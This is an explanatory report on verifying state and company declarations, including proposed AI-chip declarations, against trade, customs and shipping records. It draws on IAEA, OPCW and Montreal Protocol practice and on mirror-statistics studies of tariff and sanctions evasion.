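# Checking State Declarations Against Trade, Customs and Shipping Data with AI

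## What is compared with what?

A declaration is a formal statement, by a state or a company answering to it, about goods that worry other states, such as how much uranium a country holds or who will use an exported machine tool. The same goods also leave records for ordinary commercial reasons. The seller wants payment, the airline needs to know what it is carrying, and the customs office collects duty. Checking a declaration against trade data means gathering those records and looking for anything inconsistent with the declaration. Software does much of the searching because there are so many records, and the databases that hold them may spell one company's name in several ways.

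Arms inspectors, sanctions investigators and customs officers all use this method to some extent. A newer question is whether it would work for AI chips, the processors built to train or run large AI models, which usually travel inside a server. If a country declared how many it had, could anyone check the number against records of shipments into the country? And would those records reveal diversion, meaning delivery of controlled goods to a user or place other than the one declared or licensed?

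### Who declares, and to whom

States make some declarations under treaties. Parties to nuclear safeguards agreements declare nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare certain chemicals and the plants that make them. No treaty yet requires states to declare their AI chips.

The diplomacy of late 2026 did not produce one either. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel to discuss AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When their presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That same month ten countries, including the United States, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates but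 not China, signed a statement against unauthorized transfer or misuse of AI technology, which Combs (2026) describes in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*.

Only proposals therefore describe what a state's chip declaration might contain. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a register with the location, type and quantity of chips, and serial numbers where they exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds documents that track components from firm to firm along the supply chain.

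Company declarations to an export-control authority, on the other hand, already exist. Companies usually make them when applying for an export license, a government document that authorizes the export of particular goods, in a stated quantity or value, to a particular destination. The applicant must state what it wants to ship and who the end user is, meaning the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule in force since November 19, extends the license requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that the risk of diversion there is higher than normal. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter, or whoever later re-exports or transfers the chips, files reports about the transaction,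 as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Some company declarations are already numerical. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, on licenses for selling chips to China, capped a company's total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of what it shipped to customers for use in the United States. Checking compliance means comparing the two totals, but the second counts only chips "for end use" in the country, so a checker would also need to know where the chips went after American buyers received them.

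### One server, from chip plant to data center

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's tariff ruling of March 31, 2026, *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), describes the first part of a real server's journey. The machine is a GB300 NVL72, a cabinet with 18 trays, each holding two ordinary processors and four graphics processors, which are the AI chips, for a total of 72 AI chips. The trays come from Taiwan. Workers in Mexico slide them into the cabinet, fill the cooling system, add a power module and a network switch, run the cables, test the machine and pack it for the United States. To bring in the rest of the paperwork, suppose an American distributor then sells the cabinet to a reseller in Singapore, which supplies it to a data center in Malaysia.

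The first record is the sales invoice. The chip plant writes one for the company that builds the trays, listing the buyer, goods, quantity and price, and every later seller writes another. If the plant and the tray builder are both in Taiwan, the chips cross no border at this step, so the invoice and packing list may be the only records of the move.

At each border crossing the exporter, or an agent, sends an export filing to the authorities. Customs officers often call this a declaration too; the clearer name for the entry filed for one shipment is a customs record. The American version has a published list of fields, which eCFR's *Electronic Export Information data elements* sets out (eCFR is the US government's online edition of its regulations). For the sale to Singapore, the distributor would have to give:

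- its own name and the address where the goods began their journey;
- the recipient abroad, and whether that recipient is a direct consumer, a government entity, a reseller or something else;
- the country of ultimate destination, the carrier and the port of export;
- a ten-digit goods code, a description in English, the quantity, the weight in kilograms and the value in dollars;
- the license number, if the goods need a license.

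Exporters of used cars must also supply the vehicle's identification number. The list has no field for the serial number of a server or chip. An official reading export filings can therefore see that a cabinet of a certain kind, weight and price left for Singapore, but not which one.

The carrier issues the next document, an air waybill for a flight or a bill of lading for a voyage. Both describe the cargo and set the terms and price of carrying it, and a bill of lading can also serve as a receipt and proof of title. The carrier's manifest compiles these documents for everything on board. eCFR's *General Requirements* requires US export carriers to mark each cargo on the manifest with a reference to its export filing, or the reason there is none, so officials can link the manifest to the filing. The filing must include the booking number for goods sent by sea, but the air waybill number is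 optional. Ships also report their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which is independent of the shipper's paperwork.

When goods arrive, the importer or a customs broker files an import entry with the importer's name, the goods code, the value and the country of origin. The country of origin can differ from the country the goods arrive from. American customs officials decided that the GB300 cabinet, which arrives from Mexico, is Taiwanese for the purpose of extra duties, because the trays give the cabinet its character and assembly in Mexico does not turn them into a new article.

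The last two records describe companies and machines rather than shipments. The first is the company registration of the reseller and of the data center operator, which gives a name, an address, directors and, in many countries, shareholders. It may not name the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The second is the data center's inventory of the machines it runs, ideally with each one's model, serial number and position in the hall. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, came to center on comparing what the company had imported with what stood in its halls. When inspectors do this for a whole stock, adding arrivals and subtracting departures, they call it a material balance.

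These records differ a good deal in who can read them and in who has a reason to falsify them.

| Record | Who can usually see it | Who gains from a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Sales invoice | Seller, buyer and their banks; customs on request | A buyer hiding the real customer, or an importer who wants a low value on paper |
| Export filing | Customs, export-control and statistics offices; the public gets totals | An exporter who lacks a license for the true destination |
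| Air waybill or bill of lading | Shipper, carrier, forwarder and recipient; customs, through the manifest | A shipper who wants the cargo to sound dull |
| Import entry | Customs in the importing country; in some countries, paying subscribers | An importer avoiding duty or hiding controlled goods |
| Company registration | Often anyone, sometimes for a fee; owners' names less often | An owner whom the seller would refuse |
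| Inventory list | The operator, its auditors and any inspector it admits | An operator whose servers have gone elsewhere |

Some customs records become public, and companies sell data drawn from them. ImportGenius' *Explore global trade with HS codes*, for example, advertises the import and export data that the company sells. Outsiders can learn something from such data, but their records are less complete than those of a customs office.

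Six records of one server are also weaker evidence than they seem, because several of them repeat the same person's word. The carrier describes the cargo as the shipper instructs. The company that files the export information may reasonably rely on what other parties to the sale tell it, and under the eCFR, it is not responsible for their errors if it does. A false description on the first invoice can therefore pass into the filing, the waybill and the import entry, and all four will agree. Agreement is stronger evidence when the writers had different sources of knowledge or opposed interests, as when a warehouse weighs a crate that the seller described.

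This is one reason why *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas's study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, recommends that someone other than the buyer or seller report missing consignments. Approved logistics companies would have to tell the export-control authority when a consignment has not arrived within a set time. Harithas also recommends digital waybills to counter document fraud. The study divides chip smuggling into four stages (buying the chips, getting past customs controls, leaving the port, and transshipment) and identifies 11 possible tactics across them.

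### What the goods code shows

Nearly every customs record carries an HS code, which identifies the type of good in a shipment under the international Harmonized System. The first four digits give a broad heading and the next two a subheading. Countries share these six digits, and each may add its own after them. Heading 8471 covers computers, including both laptops and servers, according to ImportGenius. The GB300 cabinet belongs in subheading 8471.50, for processing units. An external graphics processor, a box that plugs into a computer, goes under 8473.30, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025). The code therefore depends on the product the processor is built into, and none of these subheadings is specific to AI chips.

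Counting items is also awkward, because the trays enter Mexico and the finished cabinet leaves under the same code, 8471.50. A tally under that code would show eighteen items going in and one coming out, although the eighteen trays together hold the same 72 AI chips as the cabinet. Value and weight help somewhat, but the cabinet's figures also include the pumps, cables and steel.

Export-control officials use a more precise number than the HS code, the Export Control Classification Number, which the US control list assigns to restricted goods. The November 2026 rule covers advanced chips and the computers containing them chiefly under 3A090 and 4A090, as Morrison Foerster notes. US export filings include this number where it applies, but foreign import entries don't have to, so comparisons between two countries' records usually rely on the HS code.

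Importers also care about codes for reasons unrelated to smuggling, since the code helps determine the duty. In a case before the U.S. Court of International Trade (2026), Atlas Power contests duties on Nvidia boards for cryptocurrency mining that it imported in October and November 2021, and the boards' subheading is part of its argument. An odd code on a server shipment may therefore reflect only a tax dispute.

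### Goods that stop on the way

Re-exports are goods that are imported into a country and then sent out again. Goods in transit pass through a country without entering its market. Transshipment is the wider term for moving goods through a third country to their destination, and most of it is lawful. A free zone is an area, typically at or near a port, where companies may bring in goods duty-free, then store, repack or assemble them before sending them on.

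Each of these can remove a server from one set of records but not another. The United States, for example, does not require an export filing for goods that only cross its territory between two foreign countries, but it does require one, along with a code for the zone, when goods leave an American free zone for abroad.

Destination is the least reliable field. The eCFR text advises special care before naming any of eight places as the ultimate destination, because American goods often travel onward from them: Canada, Mexico, Panama, Hong Kong, Belgium, the United Arab Emirates, the Netherlands and Singapore. (Only Singapore is also among the five countries in the November chip rule, which concerns chip diversion rather than trade routes in general.) For goods shipped without a license, an exporter that does not know the final destination reports the last country it does know. If the buyer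 is a reseller and the end user is unknown, the exporter lists the reseller as the recipient. An exporter can therefore honestly report Singapore as the destination of a server that ends up in China.

Some transfers leave no customs record because nothing crosses a border, as when the Malaysian data center sells its cabinet to a neighbor. American law may still require a license for that sale, because the chip controls cover transfers within a country as well as exports. A checker would have to find the sale in invoices or inventories.

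### Anomaly, discrepancy, violation

People who write about trade data often fail to distinguish three kinds of finding. The first is a statistical anomaly, a record that looks unusual beside similar ones. For example, a Singapore company that has only imported office furniture might suddenly buy forty AI servers. The purchase is worth checking, but every data center builder has to place a first order, and no other record contradicts this one.

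A discrepancy is a disagreement between two records. For example, an American exporter reports sending ten cabinets to Singapore in March, but Singapore's import entries for March show eight. Someone may have diverted the other two, or they may have stayed in a free zone until April or passed through in transit to Malaysia. A clerk may also have mistyped a number.

Proving that someone broke a rule takes evidence about the rule as well as the goods. Suppose the exporter of those ten cabinets knew, when they left, that two were going on to a buyer in China, had no license for that, and wrote "Singapore" anyway. Then the filing was false and the export unlawful. If the exporter had believed in good faith that all ten would stay in Singapore, the same entry could have been correct, and suspicion would move to the reseller. The customs figures are identical in both cases, so it takes an email,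 a contract or a witness to tell them apart.

The US filing system makes a similar distinction in its automatic replies to exporters. According to the eCFR, it returns a "verify message" when it detects an unlikely condition, a "warning message" for certain incomplete or conflicting data, and a "compliance alert" when a shipment was not reported according to the rules. The regulation's example of the last is a late filing, which is a violation even if the server went where the exporter said it would.

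## How do treaty inspectorates already use trade records?

Three treaty bodies already compare countries' declarations with trade records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear goods, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for chemicals, and the Ozone Secretariat, which serves the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, for refrigerant gases. Where the results are public, these checks have mostly caught clerical errors. This record is relevant to AI because *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists customs data analysis among ten ways of checking a future AI agreement.

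### How the IAEA follows nuclear goods

IAEA inspectors originally concentrated on the nuclear sites that countries declared, which meant they could miss secret plants. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. A country often has to buy some of the equipment for a secret plant abroad, so in the 1990s the agency began to collect export information through a scheme that let governments voluntarily report their nuclear exports.

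The Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its basic safeguards agreement, later made some of this reporting compulsory. By May 2017, 129 countries had brought one into force, according to *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol* (Kovacic, Cain and colleagues, 2017). Each must send a first declaration within 180 days, an update by May 15 every year, and a quarterly report on its exports of items listed in the protocol's Annex II. The annex covers equipment and non-nuclear materials for the nuclear industry, such as centrifuge parts and heavy water. The version for EU countries, the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and other states, requires an export report to identify the item, the quantity and the place where the recipient intends to use it. The importing country has to confirm the report only if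 the IAEA asks.

Suppose a country reports that it has exported zirconium tubes, which hold reactor fuel, to a site in a neighboring country. If the neighbor has declared no reactor or fuel plant there, the exporter's report conflicts with the neighbor's declaration of its own facilities. The IAEA can see that conflict and ask about it without the neighbor's import records.

The list of items in Annex II is a weak point. *States' reporting of Annex II exports*, a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the list derives from an early revision of the one nuclear supplier countries use for export control. Annex II also leaves out dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The paper suggests that governments could help by voluntarily sharing more of what they learn from export licensing.

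For goods outside the annex, the agency's analysts turn to public trade records. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* follows one of them, Malin Ardhammar. She gathers a country's declarations and information from IAEA technical cooperation projects, industry websites and trade databases such as the United Nations' Comtrade. She then checks whether these sources agree on the quantities and types of goods, the dates and places, the names and addresses of suppliers and recipients, and the descriptions of facilities. Analysts regularly monitor trade in uranium and reactor parts. They look into mass spectrometers, lasers, carbon fiber and pressure transducers (devices that convert pressure into an electrical signal) case by case.

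The IAEA has asked governments and companies to share suspicious inquiries and refused orders, because a failed purchase leaves no customs record but the company that turned it down may still have the email. These reports can show what a buyer wants before anything ships. They can also reveal that one buyer has approached firms in several countries, which no single firm would notice. Baker counts procurement monitoring among the methods that reach beyond declared facilities. Because companies volunteer this information, hearing nothing from a country's industry proves very little.

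The IAEA then combines trade findings with inspection results and other information to evaluate the country as a whole. If an outlier still looks odd after the comparison, the agency can write to the government or send inspectors, for example to check that a facility matches its declared design.

### Searching trade statistics for one instrument

*Understanding nuclear trade*, by Versino, Cojazzi and Contini of the Joint Research Centre, uses an example to show what public statistics can and cannot reveal. The Centre has helped the IAEA find and assess trade data since 2007. The example is a pressure transducer of the kind that a centrifuge plant uses to monitor uranium hexafluoride, the gas it processes to separate uranium isotopes. Chemical plants and semiconductor factories use the same instrument.

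To search trade statistics for a controlled good, an analyst first has to find its HS code, because export-control lists describe goods by technical specification. The Joint Research Centre built a tool for this, The Big Table, which links control lists, technical handbooks and HS codes. An analyst who looks up pressure transducers, for example, finds their entries on the various lists and the code that exporters most likely use, 9026.20. The IAEA's Trade and Technology Analysis Unit was using the tool when the paper describing it was published.

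Code 9026.20 covers nearly every instrument for measuring the pressure of a liquid or gas, so Versino and colleagues narrowed the search by price. They took two years of monthly exports under this code to an unnamed country and divided the value of each entry by the number of items to get an average price. Controlled transducers cost around $1,000, while ordinary gauges are cheaper and some very sophisticated instruments cost more, so the researchers kept only the entries averaging between $800 and $1,200. An inspector could then ask what those goods were.

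The filter works best on records of single shipments, or on statistics for months with very little trade. A larger monthly total can easily hide a controlled transducer. If a country buys one $1,000 transducer and ninety-nine $20 gauges from the same exporter, the average is about $30 and the filter discards the entry. Ten $100 gauges and two $5,500 instruments average exactly $1,000 and pass the filter, though none of them is the controlled kind. Published statistics don't include the spread of prices, which would help separate these cases.

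Records of single shipments avoid the averaging problem, but not every country releases them. The Joint Research Centre surveyed the commercial services that sell these records and found that the records for Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States covered only imports. Governments may withhold even aggregated figures if they would identify a single company's shipment.

All of this assumes that the exporter used the expected code. If a smuggler described the transducer as a valve, the search would not find it. Versino and colleagues reasonably conclude that HS codes are sometimes accurate enough to point to trade of interest, and that price can make them less ambiguous.

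Neither they nor Mead describes a case in which a trade mismatch exposed a nuclear violation. This is weak evidence that there has never been one, because the IAEA keeps much of its information about individual countries confidential. Baker found no known major failure by the stronger system that includes the Additional Protocol. But that system also relies on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites, so its record doesn't show how much trade analysis contributed.

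### Chemical transfers with two declarations

The OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, goes further and collects figures from both the exporting and the importing country. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, while industry uses many of those in Schedules 2 and 3. Every year each member must declare how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it exported to, and imported from, every other country. The OPCW's secretariat compares the exporter's total with the importer's.

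The secretariat records a "transfer discrepancy" only if the two totals differ by more than the chemical's declaration threshold. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) gives this threshold as 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and 1 tonne, 100 kilograms or 1 kilogram for Schedule 2 chemicals, depending on the chemical. Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that a discrepancy can also arise when one country declares an export above the threshold and its partner declares no import.

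Most of the larger transfers fail this test. The OPCW (2025) reported that members declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals for 2023. Of these, 807 were above the threshold, and 567 of those, or 70%, did not match. The mismatches involved 89 countries. The Stimson Center gives 581 out of 817, or 71%, for 2019, so the rate hardly changed over four years of follow-up. Members have also adopted decisions to make their reporting more uniform, according to the WTO, but these have apparently had little effect on the figures.

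A 70% mismatch rate sounds alarming, but the usual causes are dull. These are the main ones in the OPCW's guidance:

| Cause | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Typing or unit error | A country writes "1,500 tonnes" for 1.5 tonnes, because it uses the comma as a decimal mark, and its partner does not | The country amends its declaration |
| Wrong chemical | An exporter lists 20 tonnes of one chemical under another's name | The country amends its declaration |
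| Mixtures | One country counts the whole mixture, the other only the scheduled chemical in it | The country that counted the whole mixture amends its declaration |
| Shipment at the end of the year | The goods leave in December and arrive in January | The secretariat deducts the quantity from both years' discrepancies |
| Different concentration limits | The exporter counts mixtures above 10% concentration, the importer only those above 30% | Nobody amends anything, since countries may set stricter limits |
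| Transit countries | The exporter names a country that the chemical only passed through | The exporter may have to amend its declaration |

Discrepancies can arise even when every company follows its own country's rules. In one of the guidance's examples, both countries require a company to report its trade in a chemical only if that trade reaches the 1-tonne threshold. The exporting country declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing country 2.6 tonnes, because some exporters each shipped less than 1 tonne and did not have to report it. The convention requires each government to add up all the trade and apply the threshold to the total.

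The guidance also includes an example of a discrepancy from discovery to resolution. Country A declares that it exported 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to country B, which declares imports of 20 tonnes. The difference is 35 tonnes, so the secretariat writes to both countries. Country A finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical and corrects the figure to 35. The secretariat no longer treats the difference as a discrepancy because it is now 15 tonnes, which is below the threshold, although nobody has explained those 15 tonnes.

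A country may also reply that it checked its figures and found no mistake, which confirms its own declaration but does not explain why its partner's differs.

The OPCW's annual report does not link any of the 567 mismatches to a violation. The procedure mainly produces corrected paperwork, and for several of the causes a country's reply automatically counts as an amendment. The most serious declaration findings in the same report come from long questioning of one country, Syria. A dedicated OPCW team has pursued gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's initial declaration since 2014. Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a chemical weapons production facility, four research and development facilities and activities with six chemical warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the team's 26 issues were still open.

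Transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals match much better. For 2023, 28 of 29 appeared in both countries' declarations. This may be because there are very few of these transfers, or because governments notify the OPCW of each one instead of only adding up a year's trade. It is hard to separate the two explanations with just 29 cases, but individual notification does remove several ways for totals to disagree.

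### Refrigerant gases that disappear between China and Europe

The Montreal Protocol limits gases that damage the ozone layer. Its Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older refrigerants but warm the climate. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, argues in *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026) that limits on supply can push up prices, which makes smuggling profitable.

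Exporting countries report where their gases went. Under Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/12*, importing countries can choose to report where theirs came from. The decision lists possible reasons for a mismatch, including incomplete data, shipments that cross the end of the year, and illegal trade. The secretariat passes each side's figures to the other and leaves the countries to work out the differences. For the 2024 data, it invited 71 exporting countries to request the importers' figures, but only 25 received them, according to Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026).

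Worldwide, countries reported exports of 642,927 tonnes and imports of 607,251 tonnes for 2024, a difference of 5.5%. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in these world totals, so the fairly close match is less reassuring than it looks next to the OPCW's figures. Importers also named a source country for only 72% of the weight. Nobody can match the other 171,501 tonnes, nearly five times the difference between the two totals, to a particular exporter's figures.

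Data from other years also suggest that the overall difference between reported exports and imports is a poor measure of smuggling. The two agreed to within 0.4% in 2016, but in 2019 reported imports were 80% higher than reported exports. Smuggling is an unlikely cause of that gap, because smugglers usually try to keep goods out of the import figures. A better guess is that countries started reporting HFCs at different times as they joined the Kigali Amendment.

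Comparisons for one gas or one route are more revealing. Cooling Post's *R22 refrigerant smuggling a major concern* describes an EIA comparison of trade in R22, an ozone-depleting refrigerant. In 2012 and 2013, China's top 20 trading partners reported importing on average 32% less R22 than China reported sending them. The consultancy Oxera later compared the HFCs that China reported exporting to the European Union with the EU's import statistics, and found a gap of several million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, a unit that weights each gas by how much it warms the climate. Imports into countries neighboring the EU had also grown faster than the EU's own between 2017 and 2018. Oxera thought that smuggling from those countries into the EU might be one explanation.

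EFCTC's *New data uncovers a thriving black market* (2020) used Oxera's comparison to estimate the illegal trade at up to 34 million CO2-equivalent tonnes, a third of the legal EU market. EFCTC represents fluorocarbon producers, who lose sales to smugglers. Oxera measured the gap between two sets of records, and part of that gap may have innocent causes.

EIA also compared HFC imports with the EU's quota for the HFCs that companies may place on its market, a check that needs no Chinese data. It estimated that bulk imports in 2018 put as much as 117.5 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent on the market, about 16% more than the available quota of 101.2 million. These imports appear in official statistics, so any excess would have passed through customs openly.

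These gases are certainly smuggled. According to Refindustry's *EIA report tracks illegal HFC trade into EU supply chains* (2026), EIA investigators found quota breaches, mislabeling, invoice fraud and tax evasion in the Italian market, and Italy has the highest reported volume of HFC seizures in the EU. The trade comparisons are consistent with these findings and may help investigators decide where to look. But they don't link the missing tonnes to a particular company or shipment, so they can't prove a violation on their own.

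The way smugglers mislabel goods can also affect which comparisons work. EIA's *More Chilling Than Ever* describes traders who disguise HFCs as hydrofluoroolefins, which are less regulated refrigerants. If a trader uses the false name only on arrival, the gap between Chinese exports and European imports of HFCs grows. If the false name is also on the export papers, the Chinese and European records match.

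The treaty's own compliance checks mostly ended in corrections, as at the OPCW. These checks compare a country's consumption, which the protocol defines as production plus imports minus exports, with its limit. The Ozone Secretariat listed eight possible breaches for 2024 that it had not been able to settle the year before. Five countries corrected their data, which put them within their limits. Two had not yet given an explanation, and the last case was on hold under an earlier decision. Mozambique cut its figure from 1,184,182 to 652,110 CO2-equivalent tonnes, just under its limit of 655,255. Eritrea went from 17 tonnes over its limit to 4 tonnes under. Corrections so close to the limit look a little suspicious, but an honest correction by a country near its limit would look the same.

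Many governments also check with each other before a shipment leaves, through an informal scheme called iPIC. The importing country can then object while the gas is still in the exporter's warehouse, instead of trying to explain a difference in annual totals a year or two later. UNEP OzonAction, the United Nations program that promotes iPIC, counts 112 countries and the EU as users.

### Machine learning in these bodies

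Finding a transfer discrepancy takes only subtraction once the figures are in a database, but getting them there is harder. According to OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert group's report, roughly 90 countries submit declarations, in six languages, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including print and handwriting. A declaration may be half a page long or more than 2,000 pages. Staff enter the non-standard data by hand and sometimes make mistakes, so a few mismatches may originate at the OPCW.

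The group recommended an AI system to read and translate the declarations and make their data searchable, with experts approving each record. It expected this to help the OPCW identify transfer discrepancies more easily, and proposed starting with a small pilot. The OPCW was not yet using such a system. Its work on more conventional software has also been slow. Developers had built about 60% of a new data-analysis application when the organization paused the project in 2024 to focus on other priorities.

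The IAEA is further along: by March 2026 its safeguards department was using an in-house chatbot, built on a large language model, to translate, transcribe and summarize documents and extract data from them. It had also begun developing language-model tools to digitize countries' reports. The chatbot has no internet connection, and people still make all the decisions that matter for verification. The OPCW report does not describe the chatbot or the digitizing tools as comparing declarations with trade records.

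The Ozone Secretariat has made a simpler improvement by introducing an online reporting system. Of the 197 countries that reported for 2024, 128 used it. The Secretariat's August 2026 report does not describe any use of machine learning to compare the figures.

The IAEA requires its tools to preserve a declaration exactly as the country wrote it, including typing errors and contradictions, and to attach a confidence score to their reading of it. Any software for checking declarations would need the same rule. Without it, a language model might treat "1,500 tonnes" as a mistake for 1.5 and correct it without alerting anyone. The two countries' figures would then match, and inspectors would not know there had been a discrepancy to ask about.

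## Why do two countries' records of the same trade disagree?

When the treaty bodies check chemicals and refrigerants, they rely on mirror statistics: the exporter's and the importer's separate figures for the same trade, set side by side. The OPCW subtracts one figure from the other and looks at the tonnes left over. Economists usually compare the two as a ratio, because a difference of $1 million is trivial in the car trade and enormous in the trade in pressure gauges. For one good and one pair of countries, they define the gap as:

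gap = ln(X) − ln(M)

Here X is the value the exporting country reports sending, M is the value the importing country reports receiving, and ln is the natural logarithm. The gap is zero if the figures match. A gap of 0.1 means the exporter's figure is about 10% higher than the importer's, and a gap of 0.69 means it is twice as high. A negative gap means the importer reported more than the exporter.

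The formula can't be used when one country reports nothing, because zero has no logarithm. Researchers often drop those goods or switch to another measure, such as the difference between the two figures divided by their sum. Dropping them is convenient but can make smuggling harder to find, since goods that appear in only one country's records may be the ones most worth investigating.

### Honest reasons for a gap

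Some disagreement comes from how countries record trade. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, explain that exporters' figures leave out international freight and insurance, while importers' figures include them. Customs officers also tend to watch imports more closely because they collect duty on them. Both factors make the importer's figure slightly higher, so the exporter's figure minus the importer's is normally a little below zero.

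The two records can also differ in timing, because each country records goods when they cross its own border. The two customs offices may choose different HS codes for the same machine. Some statistics offices hide a trade that would reveal one company's business, for example by moving it into a catch-all code. If the exporting country does this and its partner publishes figures normally, the partner's import appears to have no matching export.

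Records can also disagree when goods pass through a trading hub. *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2003) gives the example of Taiwan, which banned direct trade with mainland China. Taiwanese companies often labeled goods bound for the mainland with Hong Kong as the destination. Hong Kong's customs officers might understand that the goods were only passing through, while Chinese officers recorded them as imports from Hong Kong.

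These causes can add up to a large gap even when the trade is honest. Suppose German companies start exporting pumps to the United Arab Emirates and report $10 million in the first year.

| What happens to the pumps | Change in the Emirati import figure | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| German companies ship them | | $10.00 million |
| Some are still at sea on December 31 | −$2.00 million | $8.00 million |
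| Some enter a free zone and go on to Kenya | −$3.00 million | $5.00 million |
| Emirati customs files some as pump parts, under another code | −$1.50 million | $3.50 million |
| Customs adds 8% for freight and insurance | +$0.28 million | $3.78 million |

The gap is ln(10) − ln(3.78), or 0.97. About 62% of the trade Germany recorded seems to be missing from the Emirati figure, although nobody lied. If freight and insurance had been the only difference, the gap would have been −0.08.

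### Taxes and missing imports in China

Fisman and Wei found a way to separate cheating from this kind of noise. They asked whether the gap was larger for goods on which importers had more tax to evade. They compared what Hong Kong reported exporting to China in 1998 with what China reported importing from Hong Kong, for 1,663 products at the six-digit HS level. For each product they added China's tariff to its value-added tax, and then estimated:

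gap = α + β × tax rate + error

The constant α captures whatever affects all products alike, and β measures how much the gap grows with the tax. The estimate of β was 2.93, so each additional percentage point of tax widened the gap by about 3%. The average tax was 36%, so importers could save a lot by avoiding it.

The method worked even though the Hong Kong figures were unreliable. Hong Kong re-exported more than five times as much to China from other countries as it exported of its own goods, and Chinese customs apparently recorded some of those re-exports as Hong Kong's own. As a result, the average gap was negative, which on its own would suggest that no imports were missing. But the same tax applied whether goods came from Hong Kong or only passed through it, so importers had no tax reason to confuse the two, and this kind of error should shift α but not β.

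Fisman and Wei also worked out how importers cheated. They added to their equation the average tax on similar products, meaning those in the same four-digit heading. Among products with the same tax, the gap was larger when similar products were taxed less, as one would expect if importers were passing off highly taxed goods as similar ones with lower taxes. When they compared quantities instead of values, they found no sign that importers were hiding goods altogether. Importers apparently declared the goods to customs, but as the wrong product or at too low a price.

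In furniture, for example, the highest Chinese tax rate within a four-digit heading was on average 20 points above the lowest in 1996, and the average gap between the two countries' records was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed products. After the government introduced uniform rates for furniture in 1997, the difference between the gaps shrank to about 3%.

Another check used tariff exemptions, which remove the reason to cheat. For fully exempt products, the gap did not grow with the tax rate. Innocent mistakes would be unlikely to follow the tax rate this closely for other products but not for exempt ones.

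The tax rate explained only 23% to 28% of the variation in the gaps between the two countries' records, even after the researchers averaged the gaps of all products with the same rate. It explained less for a single product, so a large gap in office chairs, for example, was poor evidence that chair importers were cheating.

In *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion*, Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei then asked why so much trade went through Hong Kong. Exporters had no legal tariff advantage in using it, but middlemen there may have known how to avoid paying tariffs. The paper quotes a 1997 US Department of Agriculture report on "unofficial channels" that brought a container of fresh fruit into southern China for $4,000 to $6,000, usually much less than the official route cost.

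The researchers calculated the share of each product's exports to China that went through Hong Kong, using data for 29 exporting countries between 1996 and 2001. The share averaged 23% and rose by 0.29 percentage points for each additional percentage point of tariff. At the average tariff of 19%, tariffs accounted for 5.5 of the 23 points, so the researchers attributed almost a quarter of the trade through Hong Kong to evasion.

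That fraction depends heavily on which estimate is used. Following the same products over time lowers the effect to 0.11 points, or to 0.17 if only the first and last years are compared. By the same arithmetic, the fraction is then about 9% or 14% of the indirect trade. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. An earlier version, *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, used Singapore as a control because it was thought to offer less scope for evasion, and the tariff made no difference to the share there.

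### Goods lost on the way to Armenia

Sanctions create a similar incentive, except that the buyer wants to hide the destination. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union and the United Kingdom banned many exports to Russia. Their exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan then rose sharply. All three belong to a customs union with Russia, and trucks from Europe can reach them through Russian territory.

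Chupilkin and colleagues compared what European countries reported sending to the three countries with what those countries reported receiving. The figures roughly matched from 2017 to 2021, but in 2022 the ratio of reported imports to reported exports dropped by more than 40 percentage points, and it fell further in 2023. More than $2 billion of goods a year left Europe for these countries and never appeared in their import records. This missing trade made up about half of the abnormal exports to the three countries.

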